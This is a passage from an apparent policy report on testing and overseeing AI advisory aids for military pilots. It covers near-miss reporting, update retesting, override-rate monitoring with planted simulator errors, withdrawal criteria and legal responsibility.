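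Near misses provide most of the evidence. In the earlier invented example, where pilots follow a quarter of the tablet's dangerous advice, one in 40 pieces of that advice leads to a crash, so an air force that studied only crashes would ignore the other 39.

Pilots will report that they nearly followed bad advice only if the report won't harm them. NASA has collected confidential reports from civil aviation since 1976, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. A squadron could likewise waive penalties when pilots promptly report honest mistakes with the tablet, but still punish recklessness.

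### Retesting after an update

An update can reach users without any training, as happened with Tesla's driver-assistance software. In December 2023, the company recalled two million cars because the controls on its Autosteer feature might not prevent misuse. Kahn and colleagues report that the remedy was a software update with more alerts and a text summary that drivers could ignore. Four months later, the US road safety regulator opened an investigation that covered the update.

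Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recommend that operators and software engineers develop headquarters tools together, as the Army corps using Maven did. That can produce better tools, but each new version of a cockpit aid needs testing. A workable compromise is to run every new version, without pilots, through the 1,000 recorded faults from the first stage of testing and compare each answer with the old version's.

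The total score isn't enough to judge an update. If the old version gets 980 faults right and the new one gets 985, the update may have corrected 20 answers and made 15 correct ones wrong. Pilots who had learned to trust the tablet on those 15 faults would be worse off. The squadron should reject an update that makes a correct answer on a serious fault wrong, tell crews about the other changes, and repeat the trial with pilots if the update changes the display or the kind of advice.

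### What an override rate can hide

An override is a case in which the pilot doesn't follow the aid's advice. The rate is easy to track but hard to interpret. Suppose pilots never reject correct advice. If the aid is wrong in a share *e* of cases and pilots catch a share *w* of the errors, the override rate is *ew*. Two very different squadrons can have almost the same rate:

| | Wrong advice per 1,000 cases | Share caught | Overrides | Wrong advice followed |
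|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good aid, careful crews | 1 | 90% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Poor aid, complacent crews | 20 | 5% | 1 | 19 |

Maintenance findings can separate the two by showing how often the advice was wrong, but real errors may be too few to reveal much about one squadron. It is quicker to plant false advice and see whether pilots catch it. Airport security services similarly insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. False advice would be dangerous in flight, so a squadron should plant it in simulator sessions that are officially about something else.

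Out of 20 planted errors, careful crews would catch about 18 and complacent ones about one. Smaller differences are harder to detect, since a squadron that catches 70% of errors on average would catch 16 or more of the 20 about a quarter of the time. As in any simulator test, crews will probably do better than they would in real flights.

The approval trial's results can be used to set a warning level for overrides in service. If the tablet gives dangerous advice on 2% of 400 faults a year and pilots catch at least 65% of it, the fleet should average at least five justified overrides a year. A year with none would happen by chance less than once in 100 years, so it would probably mean that the tablet has become much better than it was in testing or that crews have stopped checking its advice. A sudden rise in overrides could mean that the tablet has got worse, that an enemy is deceiving it,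 or that crews have lost patience with it.

### When to withdraw the aid

The approving authority should write the withdrawal criteria before the aid enters service, when nobody yet depends on it. For example, the authority could suspend the tablet's diagnosis function if maintenance records show 15 or more dangerous answers in a year. If the true rate of dangerous answers were still the approved 2%, the probability of seeing that many would be less than 2%. If crews follow more than 35% of planted wrong advice, the authority could retrain them, and suspend the function if retraining fails.

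Some events justify action the first time they happen, such as a crash linked to the aid's advice or proof that an enemy has learned to trigger a wrong answer. The authority can restrict part of the aid's use instead of withdrawing it entirely. For example, it can switch off oil diagnoses and keep electrical ones, or ban a targeting aid only in the area where decoys appeared. Crews can cope with the restriction if they still practise without the aid. Otherwise, they may press for its return before anyone has fixed it.

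### Responsibility when the advice is wrong

A pilot in command has final authority over the aircraft, and an aid that only advises doesn't change that. But blaming the pilot for every bad outcome would be unfair. An inquiry should consider what the pilot could have seen and how much time they had to look.

| What the pilot did | Circumstances | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | The gauges contradicted it and there was time to check | The pilot's checks and training |
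| Followed wrong advice | No contrary evidence, or no time | The developer and whoever approved the aid |
| Rejected correct advice | A gauge seemed to contradict it | The sensor and the display |
| Rejected correct advice | Nothing contradicted it | The aid's record of false alarms and the pilot's reasons |

The approval assumes that pilots will reject wrong advice, so the squadron should publicly acknowledge those who do. If pilots must explain every override in writing but never an acceptance, they will learn that agreeing with the aid is less trouble. Treating them more harshly for rejecting good advice than for following bad advice would have the same effect, and would make the aid's advice more like an order.

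Under the law of armed conflict, an attacker is judged on the information reasonably available at the time. This protects a pilot who had good reason to believe a target was genuine, but it shifts the inquiry to the people who chose the software, set the pace of work and approved the target. Rosen and Anderson-Samways suggest naming one accountable person, which makes it harder for everyone to blame the machine but is fair only if that person had the time and information to refuse.

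The supplier may be hard to hold liable. In 1988 the US Supreme Court ruled that military contractors are not liable for design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. The case concerned a Marine helicopter co-pilot who drowned behind an escape hatch that opened outwards. It is unclear how a court would apply the ruling to a learned model, whose internal design nobody specifies. A buyer can at least require the supplier to disclose every known failure before approval.

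Investigators can show automation bias as well. Kahn and colleagues describe how the UK Post Office trusted a faulty accounting system despite substantial contrary evidence, which led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. Investigators could similarly place too much trust in a tablet's log. If the log shows a normal oil temperature and the pilot remembers a high one, either the pilot's memory or the sensor that supplied the log may be wrong.
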